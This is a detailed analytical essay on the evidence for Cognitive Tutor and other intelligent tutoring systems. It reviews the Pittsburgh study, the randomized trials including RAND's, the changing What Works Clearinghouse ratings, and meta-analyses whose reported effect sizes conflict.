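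Koedinger and colleagues summarized these results as relative advantages of 15% on the standardized tests and 100% on the researchers' tests of the targeted skills. The standardized advantage was five or six percentage points, and it was not statistically significant on the SAT questions. Comparison students scored very low on the researchers' tests, so students in the new course scored twice as high but still got fewer than four answers in ten right.

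The scholars' scores help explain the largest effect. They were well ahead on both standardized tests, yet they scored only 12% on the test of words, graphs and equations, slightly below the ordinary classes. The traditional course had evidently taught very little of what that test covered. A large gain on it shows that the new course taught something the old one didn't, as intended, but not that students learned ordinary algebra a full standard deviation better.

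The effect size of 1.2 also depends on the choice of standard deviation. It uses the standard deviation of the ordinary classes, where scores varied little because almost everyone did badly. With a standard deviation pooled from both groups, the effect would be about 0.76, and the 0.7 for practical problems would be about 0.55.

### What the study could not separate

The study did not randomly assign students, classes or schools, but grades from the previous year suggest that the new course did not start with better students. Its students had averaged 2.1, compared with 2.4 in the ordinary classes, on a scale where a D is 1 and an A is 4. One of the three schools had also put all its ninth graders into algebra, including many who would previously have taken a lower-level course. If prior achievement biased the comparison, it probably made the new course look worse.

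Grades don't measure differences between teachers, however, and the ordinary classes had only three teachers. One unusually weak or strong teacher could have moved the comparison group's average considerably. The statistical analysis also treated every student as an independent case. Only 80 students from the five ordinary classes took the Iowa test. If a fifth of the variation in scores lay between classes, those 80 provided about as much information as 20 independent students, and the six-point lead could easily have been due to chance. Because of absences, only 61% of students in the new course and 67% in the ordinary classes took the Iowa test, so the results leave out many students who might have learned little from either course.

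Even if the effect was real, the software may not have caused it. Students used it in about 25 of the year's 180 class periods. In the rest, they worked in groups on practical projects, wrote their answers in full sentences and presented their findings to the class. Their teachers met to agree on standards and grade one another's students. Any of this might have raised scores, especially on tests of practical problem solving.

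The software also lacked an important part of its design that year. Knowledge tracing chose the problems within each lesson, but everyone moved on to the next lesson after three or four class periods, whatever the program estimated they knew, so the study did not test mastery learning by computer. Later versions let students advance at their own pace but capped the number of problems in each section because schools had limited time. In one Pittsburgh high school in the late 1990s, on average only 18% of students mastered every skill in a section before moving on.

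Koedinger and colleagues acknowledged that they had combined a new curriculum with new software. They planned to test the whole package first and then examine its parts. Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto report that later studies in Pittsburgh and Milwaukee replicated the results. Those studies had the same limitation, and Corbett and colleagues also credited the gains to the full course. They argued that the software probably contributed, because the gains were similar in size to those in the group's controlled experiments with the programming and geometry tutors. This is weak support, because those experiments used different tests and the programming experiments used students at a selective university.

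Koedinger was later more critical. *An Interview Reflection on Intelligent Tutoring Goes to School* (Koedinger and Aleven, 2015) discusses the study's lack of random assignment. In it, Koedinger says that the paper had "more of a marketing character" than a senior scientist might have given it, and that its argument went beyond the quality of the design. He also recalls that it was hard to persuade teachers who weren't using the tutor to give their students all the tests.

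The study was effective marketing for the course. Koedinger calls it "the initial snowball" in the course's spread from three schools in 1993–94 to 75 in 1998–99. In 1998 Carnegie Mellon and members of the team founded a company, Carnegie Learning, to sell the course. By 2015, about 3,000 schools and more than half a million students a year were using Cognitive Tutors.

### How one standard deviation became the expected effect

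Anderson and colleagues' 1995 review reported effects ranging from none to a little over one standard deviation. In 1997, the Pittsburgh paper cited that review and an earlier geometry study, and accurately said that cognitive tutors had produced effects of "as much as" one standard deviation. But a handbook chapter by Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson, published the same year, gave one standard deviation as the average.

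Kulik and Fletcher traced how the chapter arrived at this average. It used the overall results of the early programming and school studies. From the Pittsburgh study, it used the results on the researchers' own tests (0.7 and 1.2 SD) and left out those on the standardized tests (0.3 SD). From the newer geometry study, it used the gain for the experienced teacher, although the tutor had made no difference for the other teachers. The average of one standard deviation therefore fairly described what the tutors had achieved in favorable conditions, on tests that matched what they taught.

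Some support came from outside Carnegie Mellon. Shute calculated an effect of 1.02 SD for Sherlock, a tutor that taught Air Force trainees to find faults in electronic equipment. After 20 hours of practice, its students scored 79 on a test, compared with 59 for trainees who learned on the job. The result was strong, but the study had only 32 trainees. She also calculated an effect of 0.97 SD for Smithtown, an economics program, relative to a control group that had neither the program nor the economics class. Smithtown's students learned about as much as students in the class, in less than half the time. Shute could not calculate an effect size for the LISP tutor because the published accounts she used gave no standard deviation for the comparison groups.

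Anderson and colleagues had warned against this use of their results. They wrote that a difference measured in standard deviations depends on how a test is built and how varied the students are, and is "virtually meaningless except to establish the direction of the difference". They preferred to fix the level of mastery and compare the time students took to reach it. Few people followed this advice. In a November 2011 talk, VanLehn cited Anderson and colleagues' 1995 review as the source of the field's one-standard-deviation figure.

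## The randomized trials of Cognitive Tutor

The Pittsburgh algebra course reached 75 schools based on studies that had not assigned students at random. Randomized trials began in 2000, when Carnegie Learning was already selling the course as Cognitive Tutor Algebra I. Four of the five trials below tested that course, and the other tested a geometry course built on the same model. In all five, the comparison classes kept their usual curriculum. The Cognitive Tutor classes received a full course as well as the software. In a standard week, they spent three periods on discussion and group work with the company's textbook and two at computers.

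Most of the effects in the table come from the What Works Clearinghouse's *Cognitive Tutor* (2016), a federal review of the evidence. The middle-school estimate comes from Carnegie Learning's *An ESSA Evidence-Based Approach* (2023). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the course had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

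| Trial | What researchers assigned by lot | Students analyzed | Effect (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma, algebra, 2000–01 | Each teacher's classes | 255 | +0.38 | 0.09 |
| Hawaii, algebra, 2005–06 | Each teacher's classes | 344 | −0.18 | 0.23 |
| Federal software study, algebra, second year | Teachers | 270 | −0.23 | 0.30 |
| Baltimore County, geometry, 2005–08 | Students and class periods | 669 | −0.19 | 0.03 |
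| RAND, algebra, high schools, first year | Schools | 5,328 | −0.06 | 0.46 |
| RAND, algebra, high schools, second year | Schools | 5,738 | +0.21 | 0.04 |
| RAND, algebra, middle schools, second year | Schools | 5,519 over both years | +0.19 | 0.16 |

### Oklahoma

*What evidence matters?* (2007), by Steven Ritter (later Carnegie Learning's chief scientist), Kulikowich and colleagues, reported a trial in Moore, a suburban school district near Oklahoma City. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher's ninth-grade algebra classes to Cognitive Tutor or a traditional textbook, so all six teachers taught with both. This kept differences between teachers out of the comparison, which the Pittsburgh study could not do. If anything, the design favored the textbook, because the teachers had used it for several years and were teaching with Cognitive Tutor for the first time.

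At the end of the year, students took a standard algebra exam from the Educational Testing Service, scored from 0 to 50. The Cognitive Tutor students averaged 17.4 and the others 15.3, a difference of 0.38 SD that was not statistically significant. The Cognitive Tutor students also had higher course grades in the first semester, 3.22 against 2.77, and that difference was significant. But the teachers who gave the grades knew which course each student had taken, and federal reviewers disregarded the grades.

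The trial lost much of its data. The researchers had planned for five schools, but one didn't have enough computers and another made a scheduling error that gave each teacher only one of the two courses. To save money, they tested only one comparison class per teacher. The classes they tested began with 348 students, and the analysis included 255. They also dropped 11 students who were listed in textbook classes but had sat in Cognitive Tutor classes.

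The What Works Clearinghouse's *Cognitive Tutor Algebra I* (2009) considered 14 studies of the course and accepted only this one. It rated the course "potentially positive" because the Clearinghouse's rules at the time counted any effect of at least 0.25 SD as important, even if it wasn't statistically significant. The reviewers rejected only three of the other studies for quality. They ruled the remaining ten out of scope, some because they didn't evaluate the course and five because their students were the wrong age. The review covered middle and junior high schools, and Oklahoma's ninth graders qualified because they attended junior highs.

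That rule excluded the trials in Hawaii and the federal software study, which both had estimates below zero, so a school that read the 2009 rating would have learned about the best result but not the two worst.

### Hawaii, the federal study and geometry

Cabalo and colleagues ran the Hawaii trial with nine teachers who had volunteered after an information session. As in Oklahoma, each teacher taught both Cognitive Tutor and comparison classes. The students ranged from eighth graders to community college students. Those in the Cognitive Tutor classes scored 0.18 SD lower on a standardized algebra test, but their teachers had used only the classroom activities in the fall and added the computer sessions in January.

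Congress ordered the federal study in the No Child Left Behind Act. *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues, 2007) described its first year, which involved 16 products, 132 schools and 439 teachers. By agreement with the publishers, the researchers did not report results for individual products that year. Campuzano and colleagues did so for the second year. In nine high-poverty schools, the researchers had randomly assigned teachers to teach either Cognitive Tutor or their usual course. The Cognitive Tutor students scored 32% on the algebra exam, compared with 35% for the others. The Cognitive Tutor students had used the software for an average of about 31 hours over 18 weeks, so lack of use is not an obvious explanation for their lower score.

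The Hawaii and federal results are weak evidence of harm, just as Oklahoma's is weak evidence of benefit. The p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly −0.47 to 0.11 SD for Hawaii, −0.67 to 0.21 for the federal study and −0.06 to 0.82 for Oklahoma. A course with no effect or a small positive effect could easily have produced all three results.

The geometry trial is harder to dismiss. Pane and colleagues ran it in eight high schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, and randomly assigned individual students, which is rare in school trials. Each school offered a Cognitive Tutor class and a standard class in the morning and again in the afternoon. Two teachers drew lots for the morning classes and swapped courses in the afternoon, so each taught both. On the district's final exam, the Cognitive Tutor students averaged 17.0 out of 50 and the others averaged 18.8, a statistically significant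 difference of 0.19 SD.

Carnegie Learning had judged that the course thoroughly covered 80% of the exam's multiple-choice questions and failed to cover only 3%, so a poor match between the course and the exam probably doesn't explain the negative result. A better objection is that many students dropped out of the analysis. The What Works Clearinghouse downgraded the trial because of this, although the students who remained in the two groups had started at similar levels.

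The result applies to the geometry course and doesn't show whether the algebra course works. It is consistent with the uneven results of Carnegie Mellon's earlier geometry tutors.

### The RAND algebra trial

In 2007 the US Department of Education gave the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, just under $6 million to test the algebra course on a much larger scale. John Pane, who had also led the geometry trial, directed the new trial. His team recruited 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in Alabama, Connecticut, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, New Jersey and Texas. They matched similar schools, then randomly chose which would get Cognitive Tutor. The other schools kept their existing algebra courses.

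Assigning whole schools kept teachers from carrying methods from one course to the other, and it is also how districts usually buy a curriculum. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018) puts the number of students at about 25,500, but there were only 147 schools to assign. Justin Reich, an education technology researcher at Harvard, pointed out in Education Week (2013) that random assignment had not balanced the groups perfectly in either the middle schools or the high schools. In the high schools, 44% of students with Cognitive Tutor qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, compared with 38% in the other group (What Works Clearinghouse, *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale*, 2016). This difference in poverty would more likely have lowered the Cognitive Tutor group's scores than raised them.

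Pane's team wanted to know how well the course would work for an ordinary buyer. Teachers got four days of the company's standard training, three before the school year and one during it. Education Week (2014) reported that RAND limited contact between the company's employees and the schools so that nobody would receive unusual help. The early classroom successes had all involved teachers much closer to the project.

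Each school took part for two years, with a new group of algebra students in the second. Students took a standardized algebra test at the start and end of the year. The final test had 32 multiple-choice questions, and neither RAND nor Carnegie Learning had written it.

In the first year, the high schools with Cognitive Tutor scored 0.06 SD lower than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second year, they scored about 0.2 SD higher, which was statistically significant in RAND's analysis. Middle schools showed no gain in the first year. Their second-year estimate was almost the same as the high schools' but was not significant, and both Pane and the company cited the smaller number of students as the reason. Federal reviewers who examined the middle-school result in 2016 also could not confirm that the two groups of students had started at the same level.

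The high schools' average gain over the two years was 0.08 SD. In one of those years the gain was 0.2 SD, which would be impressive by Kraft's standards in a trial this large, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.41.

### Why the second year might have been better

The researchers analyzed the two years separately because they had expected that teachers might use the course better after a year's experience. According to EdSurge's *The Nature of Big Edtech Research* (2013), they suggested that adjusting to new technology and materials might have held scores down at first. Carnegie Learning calls the first year "transitional". The idea is reasonable and consistent with earlier research on the tutors.

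The other trials don't support the idea that teachers' growing experience produced the second-year gain, though. The Oklahoma trial had the largest gain, although its teachers were new to Cognitive Tutor. In the federal study, the teachers were in their second year with it, but their students scored lower than the comparison group. Both trials were small enough that chance could explain these results. According to a vendor-sponsored article in K-12 Dive, RAND found no correlation between students' improvement and either their teachers' experience or how closely the teachers followed the program. The article interpreted this as a sign that the course helped all teachers, but it also weakens the case that experience produced the gain.

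RAND's researchers also suggested almost the opposite explanation. *Carnegie's randomized controlled study* (Fisher, 2013) reports that teachers seemed to depart furthest from traditional teaching in the first year, then went back to some of their old methods, which may have helped. If so, the course worked better when teachers followed it less closely, and a company would struggle to turn that finding into advice for its customers.

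More practice with the software can't be the reason. Israni and colleagues examined the software's records for 4,460 students in the 18 Cognitive Tutor high schools where those records were fairly complete. These schools included about three quarters of the trial's high-school students who had the course.

| Median per student | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on the software | 33.5 | 23.8 |
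| Problems attempted | 309 | 228 |
| Sections worked on | 43 | 36.5 |
| Units worked on | 9 | 10 |

Students spent nearly 30% less time on the software in the second year, when the course seemed to work, than in the first. Even in the first year, they spent much less time on it than the company's recommended two 45-minute periods a week, which would come to 54 hours over 36 weeks. Use rose in Michigan, Louisiana and Connecticut but fell in Texas, Kentucky and New Jersey. Israni and colleagues suggest that schools may have been directing the software toward the students who benefited most and away from those who didn't benefit, but their records can't confirm this.

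Schools also changed what students worked on. In the first year, most students went through the units in the standard order, so few reached the later ones. In the second year, some schools asked Carnegie Learning for versions that followed their state's standards or testing schedule, and Texas schools switched to these almost entirely. More students than in the first year then worked on equations with variables on both sides, the 17th topic in the standard sequence. Students who covered more of the material on the final test could plausibly have gained more from fewer hours. The trial didn't randomly assign schools to customized versions, so it didn't test this directly.

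It remains a serious possibility that these results differ only by chance, since a constant effect of about 0.05 SD would fall within the 95% confidence interval of every algebra result from Oklahoma, Hawaii, the federal study and RAND's two years in high schools. But Israni and colleagues describe the second-year effect as significantly larger than the first, and the same schools took part in both years. Something may really have changed in those schools, but there isn't much evidence for any of the explanations.

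### Moving on without mastery

If mastery learning makes Cognitive Tutor effective, students should learn most where schools let the software work as designed. Israni and colleagues used the records to check how often schools did so.

A student could leave a section in four ways. The program could promote the student, either because it estimated that they had mastered the section's skills or because they had run out of problems without mastering them. A teacher could move the student to a different section, whatever the program's estimate. Or the student could stop using the software, usually because the school year had ended.

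| How work on a section ended | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 84.7% | 80.8% |
| Promoted without mastery | 13.1% | 14.7% |
| Reassigned by the teacher | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Student stopped partway through | 1.3% | 2.4% |

The course had a larger effect in the second year, even though students that year left sections without mastering them more often and followed the intended order less. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that students learn best when they master each topic in sequence before going on.

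Israni and colleagues call these departures "substantially more common" in the second year, but the share of sections that ended in mastery fell by only four percentage points. Much of that drop came from Texas, where the share fell from 84% to 59% and teachers reassigned students in 14% of sections. In the other five states together, it fell from 85% to 83%. Such a small shift could hardly account for an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation, and students in both years still mastered most of what they worked on. The records are therefore stronger evidence that strict mastery was unnecessary for the gain than that mastery was unhelpful.

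However, students whose teachers had reassigned them at least once scored about 0.15 SD lower on the final test than classmates who had never been reassigned, after adjustment for earlier scores and background. This gap is nearly as large as the benefit of the whole course in its good year. Teachers may have moved the students who were struggling most, in ways that the adjustment didn't capture, so Israni and colleagues treat the gap as a cautious estimate of harm. They also found that the gap varied widely between classrooms.

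Teachers' reasons for reassigning students also varied. In the three states with the most reassignments, about 40% of cases came after at least three quarters of the class had finished the section, so the teacher was probably helping a student catch up. In Texas, whole classes increasingly moved on together, although the program was designed to let each student move at their own pace. Differences between schools and states accounted for most of the variation in reassignment in the second year, and differences between individual students for about 1%.

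Two earlier analyses of the trial make the role of mastery harder to interpret. Adam Sales and Pane used students' characteristics to estimate which comparison students would have used the software heavily if they'd had it, then compared them with the actual heavy users. Students who worked on more sections seemed to benefit more. Carnegie Learning cites an effect of 0.32 SD for those who completed more than the median number of topics. But a later analysis by Sales and Pane suggested that students more likely to master their sections gained less. They may have been stronger students with less to learn from the course. It is also possible that the software helped mainly by exposing students to more algebra, and that its judgments about mastery added little.

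### Three accounts of the RAND result

RAND described the high schools' second-year gain as enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, a summary by the Institute of Education Sciences, which paid for the trial, uses the same comparison and also gives the first-year result. Pane said that other schools adopting the course "might expect to see similar results" because the trial had used realistic conditions. That is fair if it covers both years' results. A news summary in K-12 Dive misreported the second-year gain as "an 8% jump in test scores" after one year.

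Carnegie Learning said that the course had nearly doubled students' growth. According to its 2023 report, the company started with a national study's finding that eighth and ninth graders typically improve by 0.22 SD a year on standardized mathematics tests. It then added the trial's 0.20 SD to get 0.42, which is 1.9 times 0.22.

The arithmetic is correct, but the figure makes the result sound larger than it is, as conversions into months or years of learning often do for teenagers. The same method would suggest that Cognitive Tutor slowed learning by more than a quarter in the first year, but that year's estimate is too close to zero to support such a conclusion. The 0.22 also comes from national data on general mathematics tests, whereas the trial used an algebra test. According to EdSurge, Reich warned educators in 2013 about the claim that the product "doubles math learning in one year".

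The What Works Clearinghouse agreed with RAND about the size of the effect but did not accept that it was statistically significant. RAND had tested two groups of high-school students, one in each year, which made a positive result by chance more likely. The Clearinghouse therefore required a p-value below 0.025 instead of 0.05, and the second-year result had a p-value of 0.04. The Clearinghouse averaged the two years' results and classed the outcome as "indeterminate".

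A good argument against this correction is that RAND's researchers had a reason to expect a better second year and didn't just pick the more favorable of two results. But a school that buys the course has to go through the first year too, so the two-year average is a better guide to what it will get over that time. For a school deciding whether to adopt the course, whether 0.04 passes the threshold matters less than whether the second-year gain would continue into a third and fourth year, which the trial was too short to show.

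The What Works Clearinghouse has rated the trial's quality inconsistently. In June 2016 it accepted the high-school results "with reservations", because students had enrolled months after the lottery and might have been influenced by knowing which course their school would use. In September 2016, reviewers for a grant competition accepted them without reservations. The Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026) lists a December 2025 review that rejected the trial because the schools in the two groups were not shown to be equivalent, and two May 2026 reviews that accepted it without reservations. The May 2026 entries still list neither year's result as significant.

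Similarly, the What Works Clearinghouse's *What evidence matters?* (2016) shows that the Oklahoma trial met the standards without reservations in June 2016 but failed them three months later. The second set of reviewers failed it because they found no evidence that the students left in the analysis had started at the same level.

### A changing federal verdict

These differences affected the product's official rating, which schools and journalists used to decide whether it worked.

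| Clearinghouse report | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2009, middle-school mathematics | Potentially positive effects |
| 2010, high-school mathematics | No discernible effects |
| 2013, high-school mathematics | Mixed effects |
| 2016, algebra course | Mixed effects on algebra, no discernible effects on general mathematics |
| 2016, geometry course | Potentially negative effects |

The 2010 rating led to a public dispute in 2011, when a *New York Times* article contrasted it with the company's slogan, "Revolutionary Math Curricula. Revolutionary Results." eSchool News' *Is education software failing our schools?* (2011) quoted the newspaper's suggested alternative: "Undistinguished math curricula. Unproven results." Neither slogan described the evidence well, because the trials available by then had produced estimates on both sides of zero, and the algebra trials were too small to rule out a useful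 benefit.

The Clearinghouse's 2016 rating of "mixed" for algebra looks more favorable than the randomized trials justify. It depended on positive results from the Oklahoma study, which the Clearinghouse's own reviewers rejected in another review that year, and the Pittsburgh study, which was not randomized. Without them, the Clearinghouse's rules would have produced a rating of "no discernible effects". The Clearinghouse's average effect for the five algebra studies was 0.11 SD. Leaving out Pittsburgh reduces that to 0.01, although this simple average gives a trial of 270 students as much weight as RAND's.

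Carnegie Learning's 2023 report is more selective. It claims the highest level of evidence under the Every Student Succeeds Act, the federal law that requires many schools to spend certain funds on research-backed programs. It cites the RAND and Oklahoma trials in support, and says that the Clearinghouse accepts the Oklahoma trial without reservations. It does not mention the September 2016 rejection, the Hawaii and Baltimore County trials, or the federal study.

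### Software, textbook and teaching

Even if the second-year gain was real, the RAND trial can't show that the tutoring software caused it, because schools with Cognitive Tutor also got a new textbook, new classroom activities and extra teacher training. Their teachers also reported using more group work than teachers in the comparison schools. RAND acknowledged that it could not separate the software's effect from that of the rest of the program. The other trials and the earlier Pittsburgh study have the same limitation. To isolate the software's effect, researchers would need to give some schools the textbook and training without the software.

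The average may also hide differences between topics. In *The Effect of an Intelligent Tutor on Performance on Specific Posttest Problems*, Sales, Prihar and colleagues estimated the effect of Cognitive Tutor on each question in the final test and found that it varied. These differences might eventually help researchers work out which parts of the course taught students something, but they still come from comparing the whole package with another course.

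A school deciding whether to buy the package can tolerate some of this uncertainty because the course was cheap. In 2008, the What Works Clearinghouse listed the price as about $67.70 per student for the software and textbooks, plus $85 for each teacher's materials. That price excludes computers and staff time, but schools would have had to buy some textbook anyway. Fisher wrote in 2013, however, that the course cost more than competing mathematics courses.

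If Cognitive Tutor's true effect were 0.08 SD, RAND's average over two years in high schools, it would be far better value per dollar than Saga's human tutoring in Chicago, even though it would help each student less. But the confidence intervals include zero, so the $67.70 it costs may buy no improvement.

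## Why reviews of tutoring systems report different averages

The trials of Cognitive Tutor tested one company's courses. Reviewers have also pooled studies of many tutoring systems in meta-analyses, which convert each study's result into an effect size and average them. The average effects they report range from almost zero to about three quarters of a standard deviation. Each average depends on which studies the reviewers accept, which results they take from each study and how much weight they give each study.

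VanLehn (2011) reported an average gain of 0.76 SD for systems that respond to each step of a student's work, almost the same as his 0.79 SD for human tutors. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper (2013), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, found gains of only 0.01 to 0.09 SD in school mathematics. Ma, Adesope and colleagues (2014), in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes*, reported an average of 0.41 SD, and Kulik and Fletcher (2016) reported a median of 0.66 SD. Leite, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?*, found a gain of 0.27 SD in American schools.

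| Review | Evidence pooled | Rules that shaped the result | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VanLehn, 2011 | 28 comparisons in science, technology and mathematics | Both groups had to learn the same content | 0.76 |
| Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, 2013 | 31 samples of students in school mathematics | Comparison with regular classes; broad definition of a tutoring system | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| Ma and colleagues, 2014 | 107 studies, any subject and age | Comparison with any other form of teaching | 0.41 |
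| Kulik and Fletcher, 2016 | 50 evaluations, any subject and age | Comparison with conventional teaching; no badly run programs | 0.66 (median) |
| Leite and colleagues, 2025 | 18 studies of 11 systems | US elementary, middle and high schools only | 0.27 |

### Which studies the reviewers accepted

The reviews by VanLehn and by Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper had little evidence in common because they had different rules for which studies to include. VanLehn wanted to know what tutoring adds to a lesson. His review defined "no tutoring" as teaching the same content without a tutor, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How good are computers as tutors?* (2013). This rule excluded every study of Cognitive Tutor, because students using it also had a different textbook and different classroom activities. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper accepted such studies, which supplied 20 of their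 31 samples. VanLehn's review also included many college students, while Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's covered schoolchildren, often in year-long courses.

The reviewers also differed in how they handled studies with several tests. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper averaged the results, and they report that VanLehn took the largest one. In the Pittsburgh algebra study, which VanLehn's rule would exclude, the largest result was 1.2 SD and the average was about 0.6 SD.

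The reviews also disagreed about what counts as an intelligent tutoring system. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper required software to be self-paced, adaptive and interactive, a definition that included products such as Larson Algebra and PLATO Algebra. Kulik and Fletcher objected that these programs respond only to final answers and so lack the inner loop that makes a system an intelligent tutor. Ma and colleagues took a middle position, requiring a program to estimate several aspects of what a student knows and adapt its teaching accordingly, but not to check each step.

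Kulik and Fletcher were strict about the quality of comparisons and kept 50 of about 550 reports. The students had to use the tutor for at least 30 minutes, the two groups had to start within half a standard deviation of each other, and the test could not reuse questions from the teaching material. These sensible rules excluded some of the studies that Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper had accepted, including one whose groups started more than a standard deviation apart.

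They also left out results from programs that had run badly. This is reasonable when the software fails, as in one study where students waited a minute for each response. But they applied the same rule to the RAND algebra trial, counting only its better second year because the teachers had been new to the course in the first. The median of the 50 studies therefore describes tutoring systems in fairly favorable conditions, though adding this one lower result would barely change it.

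Reviewers who accept the same trial can record different results for it. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper calculated an effect of −0.22 SD for the Hawaii trial of Cognitive Tutor from students' final scores alone, and 0.03 after adjusting for differences between the groups. Kulik and Fletcher used 0.03, and the What Works Clearinghouse gave −0.18.

### What the comparison students were doing

A tutoring system shows a larger benefit when compared with no teaching than with a human tutor. Most of the averages below come from Ma and colleagues, who excluded studies with untaught comparison groups from their main average. The figure for text and recordings comes from six reports that Kulik and Fletcher analyzed separately.

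| What comparison students had | Results pooled | Average lead of the tutoring system (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| No teaching on the topic | 9 | 1.23 |
| Other educational software | 15 | 0.57 |
| Teaching in a large group | 66 | 0.44 |
| Textbooks or workbooks | 17 | 0.36 |
| Text or recordings taken from the tutoring system | 6 | 0.18 |
| Teaching in a small group | 4 | 0.05 |
| A human tutor | 5 | −0.11 |

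The exact order means little, because each row comes from different studies and several have wide margins of error. For example, the lead over other software is not reliably larger than the lead over ordinary teaching. But the range is so wide that the choice of comparison group alone can turn a large effect into a negligible one.

The comparison group may also explain why, in VanLehn's review, systems that discussed each step in conversation averaged 0.40 SD, while systems that only marked steps and gave hints averaged 0.76. VanLehn had expected the opposite, because he thought tutors would work better when they responded to smaller pieces of a student's reasoning. Kulik and Fletcher noticed that many studies of conversational systems had given the comparison students text containing the same explanations. When the comparison students had conventional teaching, the two types of system did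 about equally well, at 0.63 and 0.60 SD.

VanLehn helped test Why2, a set of physics tutors, against a demanding comparison of this kind. Students answered a physics question in a short essay. If the essay lacked a step or got one wrong, some students discussed it with a human tutor and others with one of two conversational programs. Another group read the program's side of the conversation, rewritten as plain text. Across seven experiments, students generally learned as much from the text as from the conversations, and more from either than from an ordinary textbook. However, beginners learned more from a human tutor when the material was written for more advanced students. A school with only a textbook would have gained from any of these tutors, although the conversation itself seems to have added little.

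The claim that software matches human tutors also depends on the type of comparison. VanLehn's averages of 0.76 SD for software and 0.79 SD for human tutors come from mostly separate studies with different tests and students. In his ten direct comparisons, human tutors beat step-based systems by an average of 0.21 SD, although only three of the ten differences were statistically reliable. Human tutors also did better in Ma and colleagues' five studies, but the difference of 0.11 SD could easily be due to chance. The direct comparisons are better evidence, and they suggest human tutors may have a small advantage.

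### Local tests and standardized tests

Kulik and Fletcher examined 15 study features, and the type of test was the one most strongly related to the size of the effect. The average effect was 0.73 SD in the 38 evaluations that used only local tests (those written for the study or course), 0.45 SD in the three that used both local and standardized tests, and 0.13 SD in the nine that used only standardized tests.

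The type of test explains much of the disagreement about school mathematics. Kulik and Fletcher's average for 18 evaluations was 0.40 SD, far above Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's. But their average for the eight that used only standardized tests was 0.10 SD, close to the top of Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's range, so both teams found small gains on such tests. They still differ on tests tied to the course, where Kulik and Fletcher found 0.72 SD and Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found about 0.20. The second figure also includes course grades and pass rates, and it is probably lower still because Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper included weaker products and comparisons that Kulik and Fletcher rejected.

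Studies that use local tests might differ in many ways from studies that use standardized tests, so the best evidence comes from studies that gave the same students both kinds of test, as the Pittsburgh study did. In two later evaluations of Cognitive Tutor, Corbett found effects in seventh grade of 0.71 SD on a local problem-solving test and 0.18 SD on standardized multiple-choice questions. In eighth grade, the effects were 0.28 SD and 0.13 SD. Differences between schools or teachers can't explain these gaps between the two tests.

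One interpretation is that local tests exaggerate what the software achieves. The people who write them know what the software teaches and may unintentionally favor it. The comparison students may also never have studied some of the tested material, as happened in Pittsburgh. Kulik and Fletcher's ban on reused questions doesn't remove this advantage.

Kulik and Fletcher lean toward the other interpretation, that standardized tests miss much of what students learned. Cognitive Tutor emphasized solving practical problems, while the standardized tests used multiple-choice questions that, in their view, mostly measured whether students could recognize the right answer. They suspect that tutoring systems in general improve problem solving without harming the skills that standardized tests measure. The gap also appears outside software. They cite a review of reciprocal teaching, a method for improving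 reading comprehension, which found gains of 0.88 SD on local tests and 0.32 SD on standardized ones.

If untaught material were the only reason for smaller effects on standardized tests, the effect would be roughly proportional to the share of the test that the course covered. A fall from 0.73 to 0.13 SD would then imply that the courses covered less than a fifth of the tests, which is hard to believe for an algebra course and an algebra exam. In the Baltimore County geometry trial, Cognitive Tutor students also did worse than the comparison group on an exam that their course mostly covered. Untaught material may explain part of the gap in the Cognitive Tutor trials, but probably not most of it.

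Those trials also supply seven of the nine evaluations that Kulik and Fletcher found with standardized tests. The other two, of a mathematics tutor and a set of reading programs, found 0.23 and 0.25 SD. Ma and colleagues had a broader collection, with 19 studies that used standardized tests and 62 that used researchers' own tests. When they gave large and small studies fairly similar weight, the averages for the two types of test were nearly the same, at 0.42 and 0.41 SD. When they weighted studies mainly by size, the average was lower for standardized tests, at 0.27 SD compared with 0.40 SD.

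Ma and colleagues' result seriously challenges the idea that gains always shrink sharply on a broad test. However, they accepted weaker studies than Kulik and Fletcher did. Studies that neither randomized students nor adjusted for their starting level averaged 0.54 SD, compared with 0.31 for randomized ones. The average for tutoring systems in general probably lies between the figures of 0.13 and 0.42. Leite and colleagues also found that the type of learning outcome and whether researchers measured it immediately were among the most important influences on the size of the effect.

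### Different effects within one test

A single test score can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. Sales and colleagues estimated the effects on all 32 questions in the RAND trial's algebra test together, because separate analyses would have shown large effects on some questions by chance. They assumed that the effects followed a bell curve, which pulls extreme estimates toward the average.

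Cognitive Tutor's effect varied between questions in both years and in both middle and high schools. In high schools, its average effect in the second year was 0.13 on the log-odds scale, or about three percentage points for a student with an even chance of answering correctly. The standard deviation between questions was about 0.17, or four points. If the effects followed a bell curve, the course lowered performance on roughly a fifth of the questions even in its successful year. In middle schools, the average was close to zero, but the standard deviation was about 0.3, or 7.5 points, so the course apparently helped students with about half the questions and made them worse at the rest.

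In the first year, high-school students who had the course did worse on several questions that required rearranging algebraic expressions. That deficit disappeared in the second year, and the clearest gains were on questions about the graphs of functions. The pattern across questions was fairly stable between the high schools' two years, with a correlation of about 0.69, so it was more than random noise. An exam with more questions about graphs would probably have produced a larger effect for the same course and students.

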